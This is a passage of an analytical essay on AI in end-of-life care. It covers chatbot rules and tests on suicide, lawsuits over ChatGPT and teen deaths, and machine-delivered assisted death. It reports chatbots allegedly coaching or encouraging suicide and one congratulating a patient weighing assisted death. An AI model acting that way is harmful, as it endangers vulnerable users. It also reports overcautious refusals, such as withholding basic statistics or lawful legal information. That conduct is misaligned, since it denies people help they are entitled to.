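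People who see no moral difference between killing and letting die will find this too simple. They might think it right to end the life of a patient whose distress nobody could relieve and who would certainly have asked to die. But their reason would be that death would benefit her, and the prediction would only be evidence of that benefit. Calling her death voluntary because software predicted she would ask for it would hide their real reason for ending her life.

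A directive can authorise what a prediction can't, because the patient actually made the request. If Anna's directive clearly covers her situation and refuses treatment, her assistant should pass it to her doctors at once. They should normally follow it, though Jaworska's argument gives them reason to hesitate if she still values her life. If the directive asks for euthanasia, a doctor in the Netherlands may lawfully act on it, but has to judge what the words mean, how much she is suffering and whether she now objects. An assistant that carried out the directive itself would be making all these judgements about a person who could no longer correct it.

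Preference predictors may be most useful before a person loses capacity. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that the P4 could fill in a draft directive for the person to correct and approve. In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in Taiwan with a website whose AI assistants ask people about their values, answer medical questions and go through the consequences of each choice. In a comparison with 12 users, the assistants improved knowledge and confidence, and 11 users preferred having them. A social worker told the researchers about a patient who had said nothing during an ordinary consultation and chosen to receive every treatment. The astonished family kept asking questions afterwards and learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient signed a new directive.

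Anna could use such a system now, and whatever she approved would be her own stated wish. But a draft can influence the person who reads it, so a clinician should ask her to explain each choice in her own words before she signs.

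## How do chatbots treat people who say they want to die?

The people who tested PreCare had set out to plan for the end of their lives. Other people tell general chatbots such as ChatGPT that they want to die, and the companies that make these chatbots have to decide in advance how to answer a stranger.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in any week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this would be roughly 1.2 million people a week. Canada, the Netherlands and Belgium together recorded about 30,000 assisted deaths in 2024. These figures measure different things, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. Still, they suggest that people in Ben's position greatly outnumber people in Anna's, and companies have understandably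 written their rules with Ben in mind.

### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook for how its models should behave, says the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". OpenAI placed this rule at the "root" level, so neither users nor companies building on the model can switch it off. The assistant should tell people that they aren't alone, direct them to help such as the 988 line in the United States, and urge them to seek it immediately if they are in imminent danger.

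The rule also covers people who never mention suicide. In one of OpenAI's examples, which closely resembles Ben's case, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks what would otherwise be an ordinary shopping question. OpenAI counts a straightforward answer as a violation because it ignores what the rest of the message suggests.

Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI wanted to maximise users' autonomy and keep most rules adjustable, partly to avoid paternalism. It also wanted the assistant not to overstep in an emergency. If a stranger outside the house frightens a user, the assistant should suggest that the user call the emergency services, but should not contact the police on the user's behalf.

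OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists the new version's five values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority.

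The new text deals with paternalism more directly. Mowshowitz quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as if the user had already decided it. That would stop an assistant from ignoring Anna's refusal of treatment because it expected her to change her mind. A chatbot could still refuse to help Ben die, because its reason would be the harm, not a prediction about what he will want later.

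Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, relies more on judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says that Claude should treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. It asks Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives and to care about their long-term wellbeing, but not to cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. Anna's request brings these aims into conflict, because how to die is among the decisions most clearly within a person's own life, and death is irreversible. Philosophers disagree about whether a death she has validly asked for would harm her.

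OpenAI's 2025 rule on self-harm makes no exception for places where assisted dying is legal, and assisted dying isn't among the few things Anthropic absolutely forbids. A model would therefore have to work out how either company's general principles apply to an eligible patient. One model might treat her question about New York's law as a sign of self-harm and give her only a crisis number, while another might explain the law. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples in the new Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example about a patient like Anna would be more useful than another easy one.

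These documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, as Constantin reports. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

### What tests have found

Researchers ran several tests in 2025 on models that companies have since replaced. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and his colleagues wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinicians rate the risk of each. They then asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly and never did so for the very-high-risk ones. For questions between those extremes, whether they answered had little to do with the clinicians' ratings. Google's Gemini was more cautious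 and often declined even requests for basic statistics.

Many of Anna's questions would fall in the middle of that range. She might ask how long an application takes or what dying of her illness is like, and the reply could depend on which chatbot she used.

Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 chatbots by writing to them as someone whose suicidal thoughts were getting steadily worse. No chatbot met the team's original criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a more relaxed standard, and the other 14 gave inadequate responses.

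Later that year, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that cut the responses falling short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. The reduction alone doesn't show how many bad responses remain, but an accompanying blog post reported that on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version.

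OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the 9 percent failure rate does not describe ordinary use. The company also set the standards and used automated grading. When its experts graded responses themselves, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the "correct" answer depends partly on who is judging, as it does in assessments of capacity.

In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its tests found failures in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The rating covers a product for teenagers, so it is weak evidence of how the chatbot treats adults, and it can't show how often bad responses occur.

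Most of this testing measures how well a chatbot protects someone in danger. A chatbot that answered all of Anna's questions with a crisis number would probably do well on Pichowicz and colleagues' test, though McBain's team would have caught some of its unnecessary refusals. Testers could include a patient who says she has a terminal illness and asks what the law allows, then count how often the chatbot withholds lawful information as well as how often it gives dangerous help.

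### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it took care. The family alleges that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. They also allege that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

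The family later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice relaxed its restrictions on discussing suicide, as Harrison Dupré reported in Futurism. The family based this partly on changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Publishing the rules benefits the public because it lets outsiders see what OpenAI has changed, even though it gave the family evidence against the company.

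OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it of having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still do harm in the rest of the conversation, so the count doesn't refute the family's main allegation. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation, because he might have died even without using ChatGPT. But safeguards are meant to protect people with such a history, and if he disclosed it, the company had more reason to expect danger.

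The claims remain undecided. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, coordinated the family's case with others against OpenAI so that one judge could handle their shared questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases and reported that Murphy had paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, from November, reported that the families were still finding out whether the company could be held legally responsible.

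*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December. In the newest, a father alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to take his own life. A ban on supplying the means of suicide wouldn't prevent what he describes, which is encouragement. It would also be hard to ban such discussions without stopping a philosophy student from asking whether life has meaning, or Anna from asking whether her own life still does.

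### The states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot assisted some users' suicides or failed to discourage them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but coordinated their suits, which share lawyers and large identical passages. Florida had sued in June. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policy.

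The states may have an easier task than the Raines in one respect. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public about safety has to show what the company claimed and what it knew, but it may not have to prove that a chatbot caused any particular death.

California and New York have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human, and to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It also allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

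Anna's assistant talks to her every day and remembers what she tells it, so it could well count as a companion. If she said she wanted to die, a terminal illness wouldn't exempt the operator from giving her a crisis number under either law. The reply could include more than the number. California's ban on suicide content probably doesn't prevent a chatbot from plainly describing the state's assisted-dying law, the End of Life Option Act, because the Act provides that actions taken under it don't legally constitute suicide. A cautious company might still avoid describing it.

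### "Congratulations!"

In 2026 a terminally ill person in Western Australia told a chatbot they were considering voluntary assisted dying, which is lawful there. The chatbot replied with "Congratulations!", "great to hear from you" and "that is wonderful news!" (The Queenslander, *‘Congratulations!’ AI tells user mulling assisted death*, 2026). The patient emailed their MP, Andrew Hastie, who described the exchange to a parliamentary inquiry on 18 September. He said it showed how far the chatbot fell short of society's ethical standards.

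This is one second-hand account of an unnamed chatbot, so it can't show how common such replies are. The phrases resemble stock replies to a customer with good news. If they were, the chatbot probably responded to the fact that someone had announced a plan without registering what the plan was. A crude system can make this mistake without any design flaw specific to suicide.

Congratulating the patient was tactless and, worse, treated a decision they were still considering as made and right. A relative who said "that is wonderful news" would be putting pressure on them, and a patient who already feared being a burden could feel the same pressure from a machine. A crisis script would also have served this patient badly, since they were weighing a lawful option and may not have been in immediate danger.

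A better first reply could have been short: "I'm sorry you're facing this. Would you like to talk about what has brought it up now, or would it help to go through how it works in Western Australia?" This reply neither approves nor disapproves. Because the patient raised the subject, it also avoids Velleman's objection that mentioning assisted death can itself be an offer.

If the patient chose to talk, the chatbot could ask the same opening questions that Anna's assistant should ask. If they wanted information, it could explain their lawful options, tell them they could stop at any point and help them write down questions for a doctor. Throughout, it should make it easy to reach a person, such as a palliative care nurse or someone on a crisis line.

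Explaining who qualifies for assisted dying is legally riskier for a chatbot in Australia than in California. In 2023 the Federal Court of Australia ruled that voluntary assisted dying counts as suicide under a federal law against using phone or internet services to counsel or incite suicide. Explaining who qualifies is very different from inciting anyone, but a company's lawyers might still prefer that its chatbot say nothing. The same explanation could therefore legally count as being about suicide in Perth but not in Los Angeles, which is a problem for any company that wants its model to follow one definition of self-harm everywhere.

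### An answer that both could receive

The suggested reply depends on the patient telling the truth, which a chatbot usually can't verify. Anyone can type that they are terminally ill, and someone who really is may not mention it.

Even if chatbots guessed better, most of the people who got the answer meant for Anna could still be like Ben. In an invented example, 1,000 people tell a chatbot they want to die, of whom 20 are eligible for an assisted death and 980 are closer to Ben. If the chatbot sorts 95 percent of each group correctly, it recognises 19 of the eligible patients but wrongly classes 49 of the others as eligible. Of the 68 people who get the answer meant for Anna, 72 percent are like Ben.

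The answer meant for Anna must therefore be safe to give Ben. An outline of New York's law meets this test. Ben would learn from it that he doesn't qualify, and the chatbot could then ask what had made him wonder. Information about suicide methods fails the test, because he could use it to kill himself. Agreeing that a person would be better off dead also fails, and it would put pressure on Anna as well.

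OpenAI already varies its models' behaviour according to what people say about themselves. When it added principles for teenagers, it explained that users who give an age under 18 when they sign up get extra care on subjects including self-harm and suicide. An adult who falsely claims to be 15 only gets a more cautious chatbot, but if claiming to be terminally ill made a chatbot less cautious, a false claim could lead to someone's death.

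A chatbot should still ask Anna and Ben about themselves, because their answers show what each of them needs. But no answer should get them dangerous help, because if one did, the question would no longer be a way to understand them. OpenAI's 2025 Spec had a similar rule for requests that might be illegal, under which the model was never to ask about someone's intentions merely to decide whether to refuse.

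### Is a fixed refusal paternalistic?

Anna could reasonably object. She is a competent adult with a terminal illness, and the chatbot, her most patient and available adviser, won't discuss part of the most important decision of her life. It may also repeat a crisis number she has known for months. If she can't easily phone or travel, a human adviser may be much harder to reach. Feinberg's principle seems to support her, since her choice is voluntary and the chatbot treats it as if it weren't.

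But the chatbot withholds dangerous help from Anna mainly because it can't tell her apart from Ben, rather than for her own good. Pharmacies similarly require prescriptions even from customers who would use the medicine safely. Even Mill could accept restricting Anna to protect Ben if Ben's choice isn't truly voluntary.

This defence covers only refusals that protect people like Ben and do little harm to people like Anna. Where assisted dying is lawful, refusing to supply the means to die meets both conditions, because Anna's doctors can assess her and then provide what the law allows. Refusing to explain the law or discuss palliative care would harm her considerably and do very little for Ben. If the company really refuses these because it fears a lawsuit, it can't claim to be protecting anyone.

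Anna has a stronger complaint if she lives in England, where no doctor may help her die. If a chatbot refuses, she has no safer source of the same help. A defender of the refusal can reply that Parliament has prohibited this help, and that a chatbot shouldn't secretly provide it to anyone who asks. The chatbot could still tell her accurately what the law is, explain her right to refuse treatment and help her get better pain relief. She still wouldn't get what she asked for, and a supporter of assisted dying will regard this as a real loss.

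Askell and Carlsmith's general account of when to use fixed rules supports a firm rule on means of suicide. They favour rules when mistakes would be very serious, when a model's own judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate it. All three conditions apply when someone asks a chatbot for help to die. A rule can also let the chatbot avoid judging a person's capacity, which the capacity research shows even trained clinicians do inconsistently.

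They also fear that training Claude to follow a rigid rule, such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations even when this doesn't serve the person, might generalise into caring more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. An assistant that recited a crisis number every time Anna mentioned her illness would be acting in much the same way. A company can set firm limits on what its chatbot will supply and still leave it free to listen, answer questions and notice that she has already called the number.

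If a hospice provided the chatbot, the staff would know who Anna was, what illness she had and whether doctors had approved her application. That would remove some of the uncertainty, so the chatbot could safely discuss her case in more detail. But a hospice that built on OpenAI's model couldn't switch off the root rule against enabling self-harm. Its chatbot could help her prepare for an approved death only if OpenAI didn't count that death as self-harm. OpenAI could settle the question by adding her case to the Spec.

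## What changes if a machine, and not a doctor, carries out the request?

Suppose doctors have approved Anna's request, and the only open question is who or what performs the act that ends her life. Two machines have already been used at this stage. Philip Nitschke, who also wants an avatar to test people's capacity, developed both.

### Two devices that decided nothing

In the mid-1990s, Australia's Northern Territory briefly allowed voluntary euthanasia for terminally ill patients. Bob Dent, who had prostate cancer, died under that law in 1996. Nitschke, the doctor who helped him, had built a device that let Dent give the final command himself from a laptop beside his bed. If the test is who took the last step, Dent's death was an assisted suicide, though Farrant credits the act to Nitschke.

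Australia's federal parliament overrode the law the following year. Nitschke told Farrant that the backlash helped convince him that people shouldn't need a doctor's permission to die.

The Sarco capsule put that belief into practice. *Assisted Suicide with Sarco capsule in Switzerland* (Pilottin and Hotz, 2025) points out that no doctor has to prescribe anything or be present. Only one person has used it, a 64-year-old American woman with an immune disease, in the Swiss canton of Schaffhausen in September 2024. A psychiatrist, not the capsule, had assessed her, members of an organisation called The Last Resort were there, and she took the last step herself.

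Prosecutors in several cantons had warned that summer that they would open criminal proceedings if anyone used the Sarco capsule. On the day the Schaffhausen prosecutor learned that it had been used, the health minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, told parliament that the capsule failed product safety requirements and conflicted with a second federal law, according to Swissinfo's *Assisted suicide*. Police arrested several people, including Florian Willet, co-president of The Last Resort, who spent more than two months in custody. When prosecutors released him in December 2024, they no longer accused him of intentional homicide but still strongly suspected him of inciting and assisting suicide, as The Swiss Times' *Suspect released from custody in Schaffhausen after Sarco operation* (2024) reported. He died in May 2025.

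Prosecutors had still not decided by January 2026 whether to charge anyone. The Federal Supreme Court has since let them examine the devices of a Dutch newspaper photographer who had been present, according to Swissinfo's *Journalist data can be used to investigate suspicious Swiss suicide*. She had invoked the protection of journalists' sources, but the court ruled that this didn't apply because she was a suspect herself. In June 2026 prosecutors also gained access to documents from a law firm that had advised The Last Resort, Fehlmann (2026) reports in *Staatsanwaltschaft darf Dokumente von Anwalt zu Sarco-Kapsel sichten*.

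The Swiss government has declined to ban the capsule by name because such a ban would cover only the present model, not other devices someone might invent, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government sees no need for special law on Sarco suicide capsule*. The government wanted to see the results of the cantonal investigations before deciding whether Switzerland needed new rules.

### Is delivery by AI a category of its own?

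Neither device used AI to decide anything. *AI-Assisted Suicide* (Battisti, 2025) considers what would follow if an AI system carried out the act at a patient's request. It argues that this would be neither euthanasia nor what it calls assisted dying, which seems to mean assisted suicide, and proposes the name "AI-assisted suicide". The argument is based on moral and legal responsibility. If software performs the last act, neither the patient nor another person has performed it, so neither existing term seems to fit.

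Battisti also makes the bolder claim that people should prefer delivery by AI whether they think assisted suicide is morally better than euthanasia or worse. Battisti concludes that AI should replace the existing methods wherever feasible.

Supporters of assisted suicide usually argue that a person's own act is the best evidence that they meant it, and that no doctor has to kill anyone. Supporters of euthanasia usually argue that it is open to people too disabled to act, and that a professional is there if something goes wrong. A machine could be attractive because it might help these patients without a doctor having to kill them.

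Whether it can do both depends on how much the machine decides. Anna's assistant could have any of three designs.

| Design | Who decides that it happens now | Who or what performs the last act | Closest existing category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna triggers the act | Anna | Anna, using a device | Assisted suicide |
| The machine obeys her command | Anna, if the machine has understood her | Arguable | Assisted suicide or voluntary euthanasia |
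| The machine has discretion | Anna and the machine | The machine | Voluntary euthanasia, but with no human performing it |

If Anna triggers the act, it needs no new category. She has performed it herself, even if she uses only the small movement she has left, just as someone who rings a bell by pulling a long rope has still rung it. The classification matters because, as Pilottin and Hotz explain, Swiss law tolerates unselfish helpers only if the person performs the act, and treats it as homicide if anyone else does.

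Now suppose Anna can speak but can't reliably move, so she tells the assistant to go ahead and it does. It would be strange for a spoken signal to make this a homicide when a movement of her finger would have made it a suicide. The practical difference is that, with speech, the software must establish that the voice is Anna's, that it recognized her words correctly and that she was giving it an instruction.

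Small error rates add up if the assistant is always listening. Suppose it hears Anna speak 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year, and mistakes one remark in a million for the command. The chance that it would act within a year on a command she never gave is about 7 percent. If it could act only during one hour that she and her doctor had arranged, and she spoke 20 times in that hour, the chance would be one in 50,000. With an arranged hour and an agreed signal, a machine that simply obeys her is so similar to a trigger that the law could reasonably treat using either one as Anna's own act. Legislators would have to put this into law in advance, because otherwise a prosecutor would decide the question after somebody had died.

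A machine with discretion would receive Anna's signal and then decide whether to proceed, perhaps based on her tone of voice or on the fact that her son had just left the room upset. Her decision would no longer settle the matter. The machine would have the role that a doctor has in voluntary euthanasia, and calling the result a suicide would hide that. Its designers could limit its discretion to stopping, so that it could never start without her signal. This would be far safer than letting it choose the moment, but it would make the machine another gatekeeper, and Nitschke wants to get rid of gatekeepers.

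Battisti's case is therefore strongest for machines with the least discretion. A trigger or an obedient machine preserves the evidence that Anna acted herself, spares her doctor the task, and works for almost anyone who could make a valid request, since a person must be able to communicate to have capacity. Such a machine hardly needs AI, except perhaps to decode the signals of someone whose speech or movement is very limited. A machine with discretion does need AI, but its discretion weakens the evidence that the death was the patient's own decision.

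Having a machine that works well would be a poor reason to replace the existing methods. Some patients would want a doctor they have known for twenty years to carry out the request, and removing that option would make their deaths worse for the sake of a classification they don't care about.

### Who would answer for the death?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they could know how it would behave and had control over it. But a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argued that for some of these actions, no human meets the usual conditions for responsibility.

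Robert Sparrow applied this idea to autonomous weapons in 2007 and considered who might be to blame if one committed a war crime. The programmers might have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commanding officer doesn't control which target it chooses. The weapon can't be responsible, because nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, since a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths.

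The candidates for responsibility in Anna's case would be the company that trained the assistant, the hospital that installed it, the doctor who approved her request and the assistant itself. If she triggered the act herself, there would be no gap in responsibility. The Schaffhausen prosecutors have had no trouble finding people to investigate, and if anything their investigation has been very broad. Responsibility is harder to assign if a machine with discretion goes ahead even though Anna has started to waver, and nobody can reconstruct why it did.

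The usual reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people who release a machine they can't predict are responsible for releasing it. The owner of a dangerous dog can't escape liability by saying the dog made its own decision. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi's short version: "With distributed agency comes distributed responsibility." On this view, designers are responsible for the design, operators for how they use it, and whoever approves a death for the approval. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) goes further, treating responsibility as a role within a system that human and artificial agents share.

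This reply works well for compensation and carelessness, because a court can order a company to pay and can ask whether the hospital ignored a known fault. It works less well if Anna's son asks why it was right to end her life that evening. The engineers could describe their tests and the doctor could explain why Anna qualified last Tuesday, but no person would have judged that she should die that evening. Sharing the role with the software makes this worse, because the software can't be held accountable for its share.

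A rule could close this gap by requiring a named person to confirm, just before the act, that it should go ahead. That person would have to answer the son's question. But the machine would then lose most of its discretion, and the person would carry most of the burden the machine was supposed to remove.

People may also feel less responsible than they are. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment suggesting that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The paper says this could give people a stronger incentive to delegate morally sensitive decisions. The experiment wasn't about dying, but a hospital with a long list of requests could also be tempted to delegate them to a machine, and a doctor who confirmed forty deaths a month on a screen might come to regard the task as paperwork.

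### What European and Dutch law would allow

*The prospects of using AI in euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) was the first legal analysis of AI in Dutch euthanasia practice. It responded to the Dutch review committees' interest in technology that might improve their procedures.

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. The bans cover manipulative systems, systems that exploit vulnerable people, social scoring, and the remote identification of people in real time. Van Kolfschooten concludes that a health professional's use of AI in euthanasia probably falls under none of these bans. The Act also exempts lawful medical treatment from the bans on manipulation and exploitation.

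Software that helped decide who qualifies for euthanasia would probably count as high-risk under the Act. Its makers would need good data, a quality management system and an entry in a public register. Patients would have a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affected them. So the Act sets minimum standards for using AI in euthanasia but doesn't prevent it.

That conclusion assumes that a health professional is involved and the treatment is lawful. A company that sold a device with a built-in capacity test directly to the public couldn't rely on the medical exemption. If the device encouraged Ben to go ahead, regulators would have good reason to ask whether it had exploited him.

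Dutch law is stricter than the AI Act because it specifies who must do what. Besides judging the request and the suffering, the doctor must inform the patient, agree with the patient that there is no reasonable alternative, consult an independent physician, and perform the act with due medical care. Van Kolfschooten examines what these duties mean for AI at each stage.

| Stage | Could AI take part? |
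|---|---|
| The doctor's assessment | As an aid, but professional guidelines require the doctor to meet the patient in person |
| The second opinion | Not in place of the independent physician, who must see the patient |
| The last act | Doubtful, because the law reserves it for physicians |
| The review afterwards | As an aid, but AI could not decide cases by itself unless parliament changed the law |

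Van Kolfschooten questions whether a doctor who leaves the last act to a device has exercised "due medical care". She also asks whether it would be fair to hold the doctor liable for what an autonomous machine did. Dutch law generally holds doctors accountable for harm that their tools cause. This rule leaves less of a responsibility gap than Matthias feared, but it also gives doctors little reason to adopt the tools. In a later essay, *The ‘Sarco Suicide Pod’ and Beyond*, she warns that it could become unclear whether the manufacturer, the healthcare provider or even the patient is accountable.

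Review looks like the safest stage for AI because the patient has already died, and the growing workload is a reason to use it there, but a program that reviews cases would be hard to test. In 2022 the committees classed 95.9 percent of reports as straightforward and found that doctors had failed to meet the criteria in only 13 of about 8,700 cases. A program that approved every report would therefore agree with the committees more than 99.8 percent of the time while missing all 13 failures. It would have to be tested on such failures, and there are very few examples to use.

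Switzerland has a regulatory gap that the Netherlands doesn't have. Swissmedic, which supervises medical products in Switzerland, said in August 2024 that the Sarco capsule didn't meet the definition of one. If it did, its manufacturer would have to prove that it was safe and worked as claimed. Pilottin and Hotz understand the regulator's reluctance, since people dispute whether assisting a suicide can be a medical purpose, but they think safety rules may still be needed. They add that classifying the capsule as a medical device wouldn't necessarily safeguard the person's decision. The capsule could work as claimed and still be used by someone who should never have had access to it.

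### What a machine could improve

The best argument for a machine is that it could widen access. Where the law requires patients to perform the last act themselves, Anna's paralysis would exclude her. A trigger she could operate would remove that barrier without requiring anyone else to end her life. Where a clinician may act for her, the machine would add much less.

A machine could also spare doctors the emotional burden of performing assisted deaths. In *Is Assisted Dying Really a Matter for Medical Regulation?*, Hardes Dvorak cites research in which almost half of doctors struggled with performing them. Canadian doctors and Dutch general practitioners have both described this burden, although the Dutch have had decades to get used to the practice. Van Kolfschooten cites interviews with 17 Dutch psychiatrists that suggest their profession is especially reluctant and becoming more so.

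Reluctant doctors can also leave patients waiting. Hardes Dvorak reports evidence from the Netherlands and Belgium that doctors who object may let cases drag on. In Oregon, only 2 percent of doctors wrote a prescription under the state's law in 2022. A dying patient there may have to search for one of them, and someone with money and a determined family is presumably more likely to succeed than someone alone.

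But a machine that performed only the last act would leave most of this gatekeeping in place. Doctors would still have to assess the patient, and an objector could still delay the assessment. To remove the gatekeepers, a machine would also have to judge the patient's capacity, and nobody has shown that one can do this safely. The argument from access and the argument against gatekeeping therefore support quite different machines.

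### What a person adds

A person who is asked to help with a suicide can refuse. *Assisting suicide* (2025) argues that people who help make a very serious decision of their own and take responsibility for it, and are never mere instruments. The article also treats the request itself as ethically problematic, because it puts the helper's moral integrity at stake.

Defenders of machines can argue that a patient who asks a machine doesn't impose the decision whether to end a life on anyone. Defenders of human involvement can reply that a person should face that decision. A doctor who finds it hard to end a life has a reason to look again for something that would make the patient want to live, and to stop if the case feels wrong despite the signed forms. Software doesn't find it hard, and it can refuse only because someone has trained or instructed it to.

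Making doctors suffer to protect patients is unattractive. The protection is also uneven, because doctors who find the act hardest may stop doing it, leaving it to colleagues who mind less. Hardes Dvorak cites a report that one Oregon doctor wrote 25 prescriptions in 2016. That doctor may simply have been meeting a need that others had refused to meet. Still, a safeguard that depends on doctors' consciences may not protect every patient equally.

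Someone at the bedside might also notice that Anna has changed her mind before she says so. Anna might ask what time her son is coming, or go quiet when the doctor asks whether she is ready. Software could watch for such signs, and unlike a tired clinician it wouldn't miss a clear "stop". But people often express doubt through small talk, and someone who knows Anna can ask what she meant. A machine that merely carried out her earlier command might go ahead without checking. It would be sensible for the machine to stop at any ambiguity, since Anna can give the command again tomorrow.

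Another reason to want a human there is to comfort the dying person. Jones, the theologian who opposes full machine autonomy, argues that dying calls for connection and empathy, which machines can't fully replicate. Most people would probably want someone with them, but that person doesn't have to perform the act. Anna might take more comfort from a daughter holding her hand while a device carried out the request than from a doctor she had met twice. Existing schemes don't guarantee a doctor's presence either. According to Hardes Dvorak, the prescribing doctor was there for only 13 percent of assisted deaths in Oregon in 2022.

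Accountability is a stronger reason, partly because a person can be held to account before a death as well as after one. Hardes Dvorak describes a 53-year-old woman from Alberta whose doctors had found her ineligible for an assisted death. She then found a doctor in British Columbia who agreed to provide it, but a judge there temporarily forbade the doctor to go ahead. The judge could do this because a particular person was about to act. A court could also issue an order against a company, but it would have to learn of the case in time, and if a device approved a request and carried it out within a day, there might be no time to find out who was in charge.

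### Out of medicine, but still in human hands

A trained person who isn't a doctor could also carry out the request. Hardes Dvorak argues for taking assisted dying at least partly out of medicine, because health systems are overstretched and many of the specialists who would have to provide it don't want to. Medical criteria also exclude some people who suffer without a qualifying illness, but can expand over time to cover distress with social causes, such as bad housing or a lack of support. A health service also has a conflict of interest if it saves money when a patient dies.

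Involving doctors does offer some protection, because they treat the sick and so should help to limit assisted dying to people who are ill. Hardes Dvorak accepts this in theory but thinks that in practice medical control has made eligibility less clear. She cites Canada, which first allowed assisted dying for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable and later extended it to disabled people who weren't dying. This shows that medical criteria can change, but not that non-medical criteria would be more stable. If assisted dying were moved outside medicine, Ben would no longer be protected by the fact that he isn't ill.

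*Should Assisted Dying be considered a "treatment"?* (King's College London, 2026) raises a related question. Gareth Owen, a professor of psychological medicine at King's, says psychiatrists will need to know what they are assessing capacity for, since deciding about treatment differs from deciding to end one's life. If assisted dying isn't a treatment, it is less obvious that a doctor should perform it or that an ordinary medical test of capacity is enough.

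Switzerland comes closest to a non-medical model. Volunteers from private organisations accompany the person, who performs the final act, while a doctor assesses capacity and writes the prescription. Hardes Dvorak suggests a separate opt-in service, open to non-medics, with proper training and pay. The German bioethicist Roland Kipke argued in 2014 that a commercial service would have "considerable advantages", including removing any danger of corrupting medicine. BioEdge's *Against commercial-assisted suicide* (2025) reports that Yoann Della Croce has since called commercial assisted suicide "morally indefensible and practically inefficient". A company that earned a fee for each death, or charged for a machine, would have a reason to approve doubtful requests.

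A trained human helper would relieve reluctant doctors as well as a machine could, and could still refuse, stay with Anna and be held responsible for what happened. But where only assisted suicide is lawful, a helper couldn't lawfully take the last step for her. To take it herself, she needs a device that responds to the movement or speech she has left, and the device doesn't have to decide anything.

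## Do people accept a machine's decision to end a life on request?

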